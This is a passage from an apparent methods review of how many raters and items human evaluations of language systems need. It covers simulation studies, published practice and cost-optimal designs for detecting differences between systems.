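The first group studies a slightly different task from the one considered so far. People label items, for example by judging how toxic a comment is, rather than rating models' outputs. Two models label the same items, and the better model is the one whose labels are closer to people's.

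In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built the simulator that the group's later work extends. For each of 1,000 items, it draws five human responses from a normal distribution. Model A's five responses come from the same distribution, so A imitates the raters perfectly. Model B's come from a distribution whose mean is shifted slightly up or down by a random amount that differs for each item.

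B's errors raise its scores as often as they lower them, so its average over all the items is about the same as A's. A test of average scores, as in an ordinary rating study, would not detect a difference between the models. They differ only in how far their scores are from people's scores on individual items.

Wein and colleagues tested which method of analysis gives the right p-value. To simulate two equally good models, they pooled A's and B's responses to each item and drew both models' responses from the pool. When B's errors were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, resampling the items and keeping all five responses gave a p-value within 0.002 of the true one. Keeping only the first response to each item gave an error of 0.063, which is larger than the usual significance threshold. Each figure is the method's smallest error across several measures of closeness, so typical errors were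 larger.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to real datasets and used it to compare different values of *K*, the number of ratings per item. One dataset, collected at Stanford, has 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. With the total number of ratings fixed, p-values usually fell as *K* rose, and the best results came from far more than five ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference between the models in mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the raters' mean.

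*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to categorical ratings, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to separate the models on at least one measure, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item. But the best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. Discussing these results in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more items to match the majority vote, and more ratings per item to match the full range of opinion.

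### Why more ratings per item can help

The mean absolute error favours a large *K* because random noise can hide nearly all of a model's error when each item has few ratings. Suppose that people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.25, that model A imitates people perfectly, and that model B's mean is wrong by 0.10 on every item. With one human rating and one response from each model per item, A misses the human rating by 0.28 on average and B misses it by 0.29. With 25 human ratings and 25 responses from each model per item, A's mean misses the human mean by 0.06 on average and B's misses it by 0.11.

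Using fewer items with more ratings each can make the difference between the models easier to detect, even if the total number of ratings stays the same. The difference is about two standard errors from zero with 2,500 items rated once each, and more than six with 100 items rated 25 times each. The gain levels off once the noise in each item's mean is much smaller than B's error. If B's errors also vary between items, a study with very few items may miss the items on which B does badly.

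This advantage does not apply to a difference in average scores. Averaging cancels noise that raises one item's difference and lowers another's, whether the ratings come from the same item or from different ones. When the measure takes an absolute value, noise in either direction counts as error, and adding items can't remove it.

Homan and colleagues also tested a measure that only counts the items on which A is closer to the raters than B is. This measure gained more from extra items. Small changes in an item's mean often leave the same model ahead, so a more precise mean is less useful.

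All three studies drew the ratings for each item independently. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores who gave each rating, and note that it would be valid for a large pool in which each rater scores at most one item. With such a pool, 2,500 ratings always come from 2,500 people, whatever *K* is, so the results cannot show whether a study with three raters should recruit more.

### Keeping track of raters across items

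*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by the same group, corrects this. It resamples real ratings and compares three ways of choosing the raters:

- **Crossed:** draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use every chosen rater's ratings of every chosen item.
- **Separate for each item:** draw a set of items, then draw new raters for each one from the people who rated it. A rater's other ratings play no part.
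- **Batches:** draw whole batches of items that the same people rated, then draw items and raters within each batch.

Only DICES allows the crossed scheme, because all of its raters judged every conversation. The batch scheme suits the Stanford toxicity data, in which 17,280 raters worked on batches of 20 comments. In the third dataset, D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. Its raters overlap irregularly, so the paper uses only separate draws for each item, and D3code can't be used to test the effect of keeping track of raters.

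In each of 1,000 repeats, the program draws one set of ratings to serve as the human standard and another, for the same items, to serve as model A's responses. It draws model B's responses in the same way as A's, then randomly alters between 10% and 40% of them. Model A is better by construction, so an adequate study should find a significant difference. The program also mixes the two models' responses at random to estimate the differences that would arise if the models were equally good.

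Accuracy here means how often a model's most common label for an item matches the raters' most common label. On DICES, with 30% of B's responses altered and 5,000 ratings (40 for each of 125 items), the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the program drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 under the crossed scheme.

These p-values are averages over many simulated studies. Each is the probability that a random result simulated with equally good models would exceed one simulated with A better than B. If both sets of results are normally distributed with the same spread, 0.019 corresponds to about 90% power in a one-sided test, and 0.045 to about 77%. Ignoring who gave each rating therefore made the study look noticeably more powerful but did not change the conclusion.

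The effect was larger both in the toxicity data and when the models were more alike. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05 for two of the eight measures. "Raters tracked" means the crossed scheme for DICES and the batch scheme for the toxicity data.

| Dataset | B's responses altered | Measure | Raters drawn for each item | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
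| DICES | 30% | Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 30% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Accuracy | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

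The fivefold increases in the toxicity data are approximate, because the program tested only a few totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. A rise from 500 to 2,500 could reflect a true increase anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

The variance formula probably explains why the results on DICES with 20% altered did not reach significance. Under the crossed scheme, *K* is the total number of raters, and the program never drew more than 100. Beyond a certain point, a larger budget could only add conversations, which do not reduce the variance due to differences among raters. When the program drew raters separately for each item, every extra rating reduced that variance, so 25,000 ratings were enough to reach significance.

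The best *K* also rose when the program kept track of raters. For mean absolute error with 30% altered, it went from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 in the toxicity data. The paper therefore recommends more ratings per item, but on DICES this is the same as recommending more raters in total, because every rater rates every item. The largest *K* tried on DICES was 100, so the true optimum there may be higher.

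In the toxicity data, the best *K* for accuracy was 1 under both schemes. With 2,500 ratings in batches of 20, 125 people would each rate 20 comments that no one else rates. A study needs more ratings when people rate in batches, but in this case that is not a reason to collect several ratings of each comment.

Results for the toxicity data with a large *K* need particular caution. The dataset has only five ratings per comment, so a simulated study with 20 ratings per comment repeats each of those five about four times. It shows what would happen if the five ratings represented the whole range of opinion. The paper calls such oversampling a "sub-optimal proxy" for collecting more ratings. When DICES was also cut down to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those in the toxicity data, which suggests that some of the differences between the two datasets come from the small number of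 raters.

The worse model, B, also differs from a real competitor. The program alters B's responses at random, regardless of who gave them, so the simulations contain no raters who favour B and very little of the variation that the rater slope describes. The crossed scheme mainly adds variation in raters' harshness, which does not cancel because the human standard and the two models each get their own draw of raters.

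Keeping track of raters could therefore matter more in an ordinary rating study than on DICES, where the rise from 0.019 to 0.045 corresponds to a standard error about a fifth larger. For 40 raters who all score two systems on 125 items, the "high variance" figures of Card and colleagues give a standard error about 60% larger than if every rating came from a different person.

### One rating per item for translations

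In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) resampled ratings of translation systems' outputs. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, mostly single sentences, from 13 professional translators. The raters marked errors, which a formula scored by type and severity. The English–German data cover 15 systems and seven raters, and the English–Chinese data cover 13 systems and six raters. Both datasets use the same 181 documents, and three raters assessed every system's translation of each document.

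Riley and colleagues judged a design by how often repeated studies gave the same ranking. Suppose a simulated study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second study agrees only if it also ranks A above B and C above D, whether or not those differences are significant. The stable ranking probability is the proportion of pairs of studies that agree in this way. This measure is strict because a single reversal counts as a failure.

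They then compared one rating per item with two, keeping the total number of ratings the same. One rating per item on a full set of documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings per item on half as many.

Riley and colleagues had only three ratings of each item to draw from. Any two simulated studies that use two of an item's three ratings must share at least one, which would make studies with two ratings per item look too stable. To prevent this, they drew a new set of documents for every simulated study. Studies with two ratings per item then shared fewer documents, so the expected number of shared ratings was the same for both designs.

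That correction also favours single ratings when the studies are large. Single-rated studies that use all 181 documents have the same documents, so the choice of documents adds no variation between them. The matching studies with two ratings per item each use only half of the documents, and the choice differs from study to study. This can't explain an advantage for single ratings in studies that use only a small part of the dataset.

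A more important limit is that every simulated study used the same seven or six people. The second rating of an item came from someone already in the pool, so it did not add a rater to the study. A stable ranking might still change with other translators, because if most of the seven German raters had an unusual preference, every repeat would reproduce it.

In the same data, the English–German rankings were about twice as stable when the same person assessed all the systems' translations of a document as when the program assigned translations to raters without restriction. One would expect this if raters differ in harshness.

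Riley and colleagues also varied how evenly the raters shared the work. Equal sharing gave the most stable rankings in the English–German data, but rankings in the English–Chinese data were more stable when a few raters did nearly everything. The most uneven English–Chinese studies came close to having only two raters, each rating half of the documents.

Agreement between raters helps explain the contrast. Riley and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank the systems identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Over all the documents that two people had both rated, tau averaged 0.85 for English–Chinese and 0.69 for English–German. On single documents, it was 0.29 for English–Chinese and 0.40 for English–German. The English–Chinese raters disagreed a lot about individual documents but ranked the systems similarly overall, so it made little difference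 which of them did the rating. In the terms used here, their rater slopes were small and their residuals large. Only three people rated each half of the English–Chinese documents, so their close overall agreement could be partly luck.

Riley and colleagues recommend sharing the work equally anyway, together with training and clear guidelines. They warn that their advice may not apply to non-expert raters.

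### Why the recommendations differ

For a comparison of average scores, the variance formula accounts for most of the disagreement. Let *T* be the total number of rating pairs, so that the number of items is *T*/*K*. If the raters share the work equally, the variance of the estimated difference is:

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{K\sigma_I^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{T}$$

If the study has a fixed pool of *m* raters, a larger *K* increases the item term and leaves the other two unchanged. One rating per item is then the best choice however much the raters disagree. Riley and colleagues made this comparison. The advantage may be small, since with seven raters, 200 rating pairs and the "high variance" figures, the standard error is only 2% larger for two ratings per item than for one. If the study is repeated with the same seven people, most of the rater term disappears because it does not vary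 between studies, and the difference grows to about 6%.

If everyone rates everything, as on DICES, *m* equals *K*. A larger *K* then reduces the rater term while it increases the item term, and the variance is smallest when:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_I}\sqrt{T}$$

With 1,000 rating pairs, the best *K* is about 25 in the "high variance" setting and about 10 in the "low variance" setting. So a researcher who studies only crossed layouts will conclude that three to five ratings per item are too few, even for comparing averages.

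But the benefit comes from the extra raters, and the earlier comparison of 300 rating pairs showed that they don't have to rate the same items. In the "high variance" setting, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.09 if 25 raters share the same 40 items, and about 0.07 if each rates a different set of 40.

Korn and Welty use a restaurant example to argue for more ratings per item. One design asks 1,000 people to try one meal each, and the other asks 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Both produce 1,000 ratings. Suppose two kitchens make each meal and people score both versions. With the "high variance" figures, the design with 1,000 people could detect an average difference between the kitchens of about 0.04, while the design with 20 people could detect only a difference of nearly 0.10 or more.

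More raters per dish are better, however, for estimating the difference between the two versions of a single dish. With twenty raters, the standard error of that difference is about 0.09. With only one rater per dish, it is 0.38, and the result for any particular dish is nearly worthless. Researchers who need to know what people think of each item therefore have to collect many ratings per item. Measures that compare a model with the full range of human opinion also depend on having many ratings per item.

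Even then, collecting more ratings on fewer items is not always best. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* studies how well a few panel members' labels for an item predict the rest of the panel's labels.

In all three collections of emotion labels that *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested, the first extra label improved the predictions two to three times as much as the second. For all 15 fixed label totals, spreading the labels over all the items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant for 14. The aim was to predict opinion on as many items as possible, and an item with no labels is very hard to predict. The paper does not present this as a rule for every project.

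### Estimates from chatbots and recommenders

The better design for a study depends on how large the variances are, and three datasets from recent studies give some idea of their size. In the comparison of short stories described earlier, all seven raters judged every pair of stories, so *K* and *m* were the same. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a median variance of 0.38 between raters and 0.28 between story pairs, on the logit scale. With seven raters and 20 pairs in each comparison, the rater term is 0.38/7, or 0.054, and the pair term is 0.28/20, or 0.014. Adding raters would therefore have helped much more than adding story pairs.

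One of the seven raters preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of the 60 pairs, and another preferred it in 80%. If all seven had the same preference, their percentages would typically have differed from the average of 55% by only about six points.

In the emoji study, differences in the three raters' harshness made up 29.1% of the random variance, and their personal reactions to particular sentences another 22.9%. One rater averaged 2.86 out of 5 and another 4.35. Both kinds of difference cancel out when systems are compared, provided each rater scores every system on the same sentences. The raters' disagreement about the systems does not cancel out, and *Two Emojis of Difference* identifies one source of it. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji, while another's did not rise, so a system that produces more emojis will appeal more to the first rater.

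The paper calculates how many raters would make the ranking reliable. It uses a coefficient that is 1 when the differences between systems' average scores are entirely real and 0 when they are entirely due to chance. The study's coefficient was 0.34. With three raters, no number of sentences would raise it to the conventional target of 0.8, but with 27 raters the existing 290 sentences would be enough.

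Twenty-seven raters are probably too few. The calculation depends on an estimate of how much the systems truly differ, and a positive value is hard to justify from these data. The systems' average scores varied less than the raters' disagreement alone would be expected to produce, so the standard estimate of the true variance between systems is zero. If the eight systems really are equally good, no number of raters will rank them reliably.

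The third dataset contains ratings of conversations in which one person recommended films to another, standing in for an automated recommender. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowd workers to rate 200 such conversations on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport. After excluding careless raters, they had about five ratings of each conversation.

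Müller and colleagues fitted a model with random intercepts for raters and conversations. They define the reliability of a single rating as the share of its variance that comes from real differences between conversations. It ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging about five ratings raised these figures to 0.41 and 0.69. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of *K* ratings from different people is:

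$$\frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten ratings per conversation for accuracy and about 30 for humanness. These numbers are similar to the large values of *K* that Homan and colleagues recommend, because the aim in both cases is to measure each item well.

Müller and colleagues also report that a simpler model without rater intercepts gave a reliability of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to differences in raters' harshness, which the simpler model does not separate from noise. But both of their reliability formulas count these differences as error, and raters were assigned largely at random, so the two models should give similar results, as they did for the remaining quality (0.22 in both). An agreement coefficient that also penalises differences in harshness gave 0.28 for accuracy. The zeros therefore look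 more like a failure of the fitting procedure than a property of the ratings.

None of these reliabilities can serve as a rater slope, because the conversations did not come from competing systems.

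## What published studies do and report

Surveys of language-processing papers up to 2019 found that most rating studies had few items and few raters. Many papers also left out details needed to judge a study's power.

Card and colleagues searched papers from the main session of EMNLP 2019, a large language-processing conference, for the phrase "human eval". They found 86 papers that used human judgements to compare models, with 97 experiments in all. In 51 experiments, people rated outputs on a scale. In most of the others, they compared outputs directly.

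The rating experiments were usually small, with 100 or fewer items in 69% of them and more than 200 in only 18%. Most (57%) used three ratings per item, and three was also the most common total number of raters. The reported differences between a new model and the best existing one varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this spread must be due to chance. According to the variance formula, with three raters and 100 items, chance accounts for about a third of the variance in these differences in the "high variance" setting and about 6% in the "low variance" setting.

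Only 24% of the 97 experiments reported a significance test, while 63% marked the best results in bold or with a star. Card and colleagues point out that bold type does not always mean that the authors claim a meaningful difference. They found one paper with a power analysis, but it gave few details and did not compare its models with a baseline.

Steen and Markert surveyed summarisation papers published in seven leading conferences and journals between 2017 and 2019. Of 105 papers that presented a new system, 58 used human raters to compare systems, in a total of 95 evaluations. Of these evaluations, 55 used fewer than 50 documents. Of the 37 evaluations that gave a total number of raters, 25 had five or fewer.

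Nearly half of the evaluations (47) had no statistical analysis. Another 34 used a t-test or an analysis of variance, a related test that can compare several systems at once. Both tests assume that ratings are independent, but one person usually scored many summaries. Steen and Markert used simulations to show how many false positives this can cause. They knew of no summarisation evaluation that had used a mixed-effects model.

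The table shows how often papers left out the three numbers that describe a study's size.

| Missing detail | EMNLP 2019 | Summarisation, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 7% | 1% |
| Ratings per item | 34% | 29% |
| Total number of raters | 28% | 61% |

The surveys differ most on the total number of raters. This may be because a sentence such as "three annotators rated each output" can mean three people in total or three per output from a larger group. A surveyor would record a total of three under the first reading and a missing total under the second.

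The assignment of raters to summaries was fully described for only 26 of the 95 summarisation evaluations. In almost all of the 26, the same few people scored every summary. That layout is easy to describe, so these evaluations may not be typical of the rest. Full descriptions were less common for crowdsourced evaluations (6 of 49) than for the others (20 of 46).

As Card and colleagues note, van der Lee and colleagues had already found, in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2019), that researchers run human evaluations in very different ways and leave out many details when they report them. Van der Lee and colleagues also recommended mixed-effects models for the analysis. The surveys by Card and colleagues and by Steen and Markert include no papers from after 2019, so they can't show whether practice has improved since.

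### Why readers need the total number of raters

Steen and Markert point out that a study described as having "100 items with three ratings each" could have used anywhere from three to 300 raters. The table shows how the number of raters affects power, using the "high variance" figures and assuming that raters share the work equally and score both systems on each of their items.

| Total raters | Items per rater | Minimum detectable difference | Power to detect a difference of 0.10 |
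|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.07 | 97% |

A finding of no significant difference in such a study is good evidence against a difference of 0.10 if the study had 300 raters, but almost no evidence if it had three. Readers can't interpret the result without knowing the total number of raters.

The other numbers in a typical paper do not help in estimating power. The standard deviation of all the ratings combines raters' harshness, their preferences, differences between items and noise. A p-value from a test over items leaves out raters' preferences for one system. Coefficients of agreement usually measure whether raters give the same output the same score, but power depends on whether they favour the same system.

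Reporting the total number of crowdworkers solves most of the problem, but not all of it if a few of them gave most of the ratings. Researchers can solve the rest by releasing the ratings with an anonymous identifier for each rater. Card and colleagues recommend sharing anonymised raw data, along with the code and variance estimates that other researchers need for planning.

### How some recent papers justify their numbers

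Some papers explain how they chose their number of raters. "Enough raters" means quite different things in the four examples below, which date from 2024 to 2026. Four examples are too few to show how common such explanations have become.

Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SHOE*, developed an automatic measure of how similar two descriptions of an action are, such as "lean on couch" and "sit on couch". To test it, they asked five people to rate the similarity of 500 pairs of descriptions from 0 to 4. Ratings of a single pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the standard error of a pair's average rating was about 0.76/√5, or 0.34. They describe this error as small relative to the scale and small enough to tell pairs apart.

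The standard deviation in this calculation includes everything that makes people score the same pair differently, such as harshness, personal taste and lapses of attention. The result shows how much one pair's average would typically change with five new raters. A comparison of two pairs is less precise. Its standard error could be as large as 0.48, so the study might reliably detect only true differences of about 1.3 points or more.

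The calculation is also of little use for assessing averages over all 500 pairs, because the same five people rated every pair. A harsh rater lowers all the averages, and adding pairs does not remove this effect. Noack and colleagues justified the number of pairs separately, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.83 for the correlation between their measure and the average ratings. The interval accounts for the sampling of pairs but not of raters.

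In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) asked 14 language models to turn unfinished shapes into original drawings, and crowdworkers rated how creative each drawing was. They chose the number of raters so that each drawing's average rating would have a reliability of at least 0.75. In a pilot with 30 drawings, a single rating had a reliability of 0.33, which would require seven raters per drawing. Because a pilot of that size is imprecise, the researchers used the lower confidence bound of 0.21, which requires 12.

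This reliability, like those for the film conversations described earlier, counts differences in raters' harshness as error. It indicates whether another 12 people would put the individual drawings in a similar order. That is a sensible thing to measure here, because the paper also uses the ratings to train an automatic scorer.

But a reliability target does not show the smallest difference between two language models that the study could detect. Each model completed the same 30 shapes five times, and extra ratings do not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 shapes. The number of raters is less of a concern, because collecting 12 ratings for each of 3,000 drawings required about 1,200 people, each scoring one batch of 30.

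In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to produce a stable ranking of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Raters heard an original recording and computer performances of two systems' sheet music, and chose the performance that matched the original better. Each rater did this 30 times. The researchers simulated such studies and counted one as successful if the overall ranking and the top five were stable and different ways of combining the raters' choices agreed.

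The paper uses "power" to mean the proportion of successes, not the probability of a significant difference. This proportion was 87% with 60 raters and 92% with 80, and the target was 90%. The recruitment goal was about 100 people, to allow for dropouts and careless answers, and 106 took part.

The description of the simulation includes the number of systems, the number of choices per person and the random order of presentation, but no variance for raters' preferences or for recordings. If the simulation treated all choices as independent, it would give the same result for 80 people making 30 choices each as for eight people making 300 each. The actual study is fairly safe from this problem because no one supplied more than 1% of the choices.

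Wang and colleagues used their ranking to test how well automatic measures agree with people, so a stable ranking was a reasonable goal. But the ranking can be stable overall without separating neighbouring systems. The scores imply that people would prefer the sixth system to the seventh only 50.5% of the time. If those scores were exactly right, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 90,000 choices between these two systems.

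In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) calculated power in the usual sense. They built a tool that lets counselling experts create AI patients for trainees to practise on. Each of 25 experts created two versions of a patient, one from a written scenario and one that also followed rules based on the expert's feedback. Five of the experts then rated all 25 pairs on seven-point scales without knowing which version was which.

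To choose the number of raters, Louie and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to early ratings and used it to simulate 300 studies for each number of raters from two to six. Five raters gave more than 80% power to detect a difference of 0.52 points. The model's rater term was `(1 | AnnotatorID)`, a random intercept without a slope, so raters could differ in harshness but not in the difference they saw between the two versions. Because every rater scored both versions, harshness cancels out of the comparison, and the calculation comes close to treating all raters as identical. It also assumes that the rules improve every patient by the same amount.

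It therefore shows only whether five people with the same underlying preference would detect the difference on these patients. With the "low variance" rater slope from Card and colleagues, disagreement among five raters would by itself give a minimum detectable difference of about 0.4 points. With the "high variance" slope, it would be about 1.1 points, more than twice the assumed difference.

Those slopes come from other tasks, but these raters also seem to have had different tastes. Their agreement about which version was better ranged from 0.05 to 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement. In one case, two raters noticed the same behaviour in a pair of patients but drew opposite conclusions, and one of them found the version with rules formulaic and robotic. The observed differences were also smaller than planned for, from 0.09 to 0.49 points, although four of the six were significant.

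### Exaggerated and reversed differences

When power is low, the significant results that researchers publish tend to exaggerate the true difference, and some favour the worse system. Card and colleagues call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, using the statisticians Gelman and Carlin's terms.

One worked example compares two classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. One is more accurate by two percentage points, and on 90% of examples both are right or both are wrong. With 500 test examples, power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, power is nearly 80% and the average exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

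The same calculation for a rating study shows how much the raters matter. The table assumes that B is truly better by 0.05 and that a study collects three ratings for each of 100 items, and it uses the "high variance" figures.

| Raters and analysis | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant differences | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, paired test over items | 57% | 0.10 | 13% |
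| 3 raters, test that allows for rater slopes | 7% | 0.13 | 9% |
| 30 raters, test that allows for rater slopes | 32% | 0.09 | Under 1% |

The paired test over items seems by far the most powerful, but about one in eight of its significant results favours the wrong system. The correct test with three raters rarely gives a significant result, and when it does, the estimated difference is about 2.5 times the true difference. With thirty raters, power is still low for such a small difference, but the significant results almost always favour the better system.

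Most of the EMNLP papers reported no significance test, so researchers cannot have relied only on significance to decide what to publish. A researcher might publish a system if it scores higher than the baseline. If the two systems were equally good, the new one would still score higher in half of studies with three raters and 100 items. Its average lead in those cases would be about 0.055, which is more than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

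Card and colleagues looked for signs of selective publication in their sample. If researchers publish mainly favourable results, small published studies should report larger differences than big ones, because a small study needs a larger observed difference to reach significance. The correlation between the number of items and the size of the difference was slightly negative, as selective publication would predict, but not significant (−0.07, p = 0.32).

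This is weak evidence that the published record is unbiased. Card and colleagues measured a study's size by its number of items because papers reported that most often. But when a study has only three raters, the number of items may have little effect on how much luck a favourable result requires. A better check would compare studies by their total number of raters, which many papers do not report.

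## Choosing the numbers of raters and items

The variance formula gives the smallest difference that a planned study could detect. A researcher can also use it in reverse, starting from the difference that matters and working back to the cheapest study that would detect it. The steps are:

1. State the smallest difference between the systems that would matter.
2. Decide which people and which inputs the conclusion should cover.
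3. Estimate the variances from a pilot study or from earlier ratings.
4. Choose a layout and a statistical test.
5. Use the formula to get a first answer.
6. Simulate the exact layout and test.
7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible variances and differences.
8. Write down the plan before collecting any ratings.

### From the question to a written plan

The smallest difference that matters depends on what the researcher will do with the result. If system B costs more to run than system A, a company might switch only if B scores at least 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. *Power analysis with mixedpower for linear mixed models (workshop materials)* (2026) recommends choosing this difference from earlier research and expert judgement, and using a pilot mainly to estimate the variances. The difference observed in a pilot is usually too imprecise to use as the target. Its standard error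 is about 0.05 with the "high variance" figures and ten raters who each score ten items of their own.

Next, the researcher decides whether the conclusions should apply to other raters and items or only to those in the study. A term drops out of the formula if the researcher wants to know only about the particular raters or items studied. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this decision a separate planning step for studies in which language models do the rating. In that paper, three models scored how well language learners' responses suited a social situation. The reliability of the scores was 0.98 if only those three models mattered, but 0.93 if they stood for capable models in general.

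The best source of variance estimates is a pilot with the same task and the same kind of raters. Without a pilot, researchers can estimate the variances from the raw ratings that Card and colleagues have published from their datasets. Card and colleagues also provide R scripts, which they describe as a starting point, for fitting the mixed-effects model and simulating studies. The simulations have every rater score every item, so researchers using another layout have to change them.

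The formula gives a first answer in seconds. A simulation can then allow for uneven workloads, raters who drop out and scores that bunch at the top of the scale. The researcher should also simulate two equally good systems to check that the planned test has the right false-positive rate.

Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of assumptions, since nobody knows the true values in advance. If no affordable design has enough power, they advise considering whether to run the comparison at all.

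The written plan should state the target difference, the assumed variances, the layout, the test and the rules for excluding raters. The workshop materials suggest putting the target number of raters and the expected power in the main text, and the simulations in an appendix. They also suggest recruiting more raters than the target, because some data will be unusable.

### The cheapest nested layout

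Suppose each of *m* raters scores both systems on *q* items that no other rater sees. The variance of the estimated difference is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_I^2 + 2\sigma_e^2}{q}\right)$$

Each rater also has a fixed cost for recruitment, screening and training. If these take 20 minutes of paid time and a rating pair takes two minutes, this fixed cost equals that of ten rating pairs. Let *c* be this number. The total cost, measured in rating pairs, is *m*(*c* + *q*).

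Doubling the number of raters doubles the cost and halves the variance, so cost multiplied by variance does not depend on *m*. The cheapest *q* is the one that makes this product smallest:

$$(c+q)\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_I^2 + 2\sigma_e^2}{q}\right) = c\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_I^2 + 2\sigma_e^2 + q\sigma_R^2 + \frac{c(\sigma_I^2 + 2\sigma_e^2)}{q}$$

Only the last two terms depend on *q*. One grows with *q* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

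$$q = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(\sigma_I^2 + 2\sigma_e^2)}{\sigma_R^2}}$$

With the "high variance" figures and *c* = 10, this is √(10 × 0.1548 / 0.0121), or about 11 items per rater. The target difference does not appear in the formula. It affects only the number of raters, which is 2.8² times the variance of one rater's average difference, divided by the square of the target:

$$m = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.0121 + 0.1548/11)}{0.10^2} \approx 21$$

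Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 83 raters. These numbers assume that the researcher knows the standard error. Allowing for the degrees of freedom raises them to about 23 and 85.

The table shows other ways to detect a difference of 0.10 with 80% power. The calculations include the correction for degrees of freedom, and costs are given as multiples of the cost of one rating pair.

| Items per rater | Raters | Rating pairs | Total cost |
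|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 133 | 1,463 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 | 540 |
| 11 | 23 | 253 | 483 |
| 25 | 17 | 425 | 595 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,300 | 1,430 |

Any number of items per rater from five to 25 costs at most about a quarter more than the cheapest design, so the researcher can choose a convenient length for the rating session. Using one item or 100 items per rater costs about three times as much as the cheapest design. Most of the money goes on recruitment if each person rates only one item, and on measuring each person's preference more precisely than the study needs if each rates 100.

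Baker and colleagues show the same trade-off with "power contours", lines on a graph that join the numbers of people and trials with equal power. In an experiment on attention, more than 20 people with fewer than ten trials each gave high power, as did eight people with more than 50 trials each. They suggest a design near the bend in the curve, here about ten people with 20 trials each. A formula gives the best point on the curve when people and trials cost different amounts.

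The best number of items rises with the square root of the recruitment cost. It is about four if recruiting a rater costs as much as one rating pair, and about 25 if it costs as much as 50. It also rises if raters agree more about which system is better. In the "low variance" setting with *c* = 10, the best number is about 21, and 18 raters are enough to detect a difference of 0.05.

All of this assumes that enough items are available. The design with 23 raters needs 253 distinct items, and a researcher may have only 100. If two or three people rate each of those 100 items, the study needs about 25 raters instead of 23. The number of raters needed rises much more when items are very scarce. With fewer than about 18 items, no number of raters gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.10.

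### Why a small pilot is a poor guide

The number of raters a study needs is proportional to the variance of raters' average differences. If each pilot rater scores as many items as each rater in the main study will, the researcher can estimate this variance directly from the pilot averages. But an estimate from a few raters is very uncertain, as the table shows for normally distributed averages.

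| Raters in the pilot | Chance of an estimate below half the true variance | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier for a cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 0.3 to 39 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.4 to 8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.5 to 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.6 to 1.8 | 1.3 |

A pilot with three raters is therefore nearly useless for this purpose, however many items they score. A researcher who multiplies the pilot estimate by the number in the last column has an 80% chance of planning with a variance at least as large as the true one. If a pilot with ten raters suggests that 23 raters will be enough, this adjustment raises the number to about 37.

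The uncertainty is greater if the main study will use a different number of items per rater. The researcher must then separate the rater slope from the noise in each average, because adding items reduces only the noise. With ten pilot raters and ten items each, the standard error of the estimated slope variance is about 0.013, roughly as large as the true value of 0.012 in the "high variance" setting, so a researcher can easily conclude from such a pilot that raters do not differ at all.

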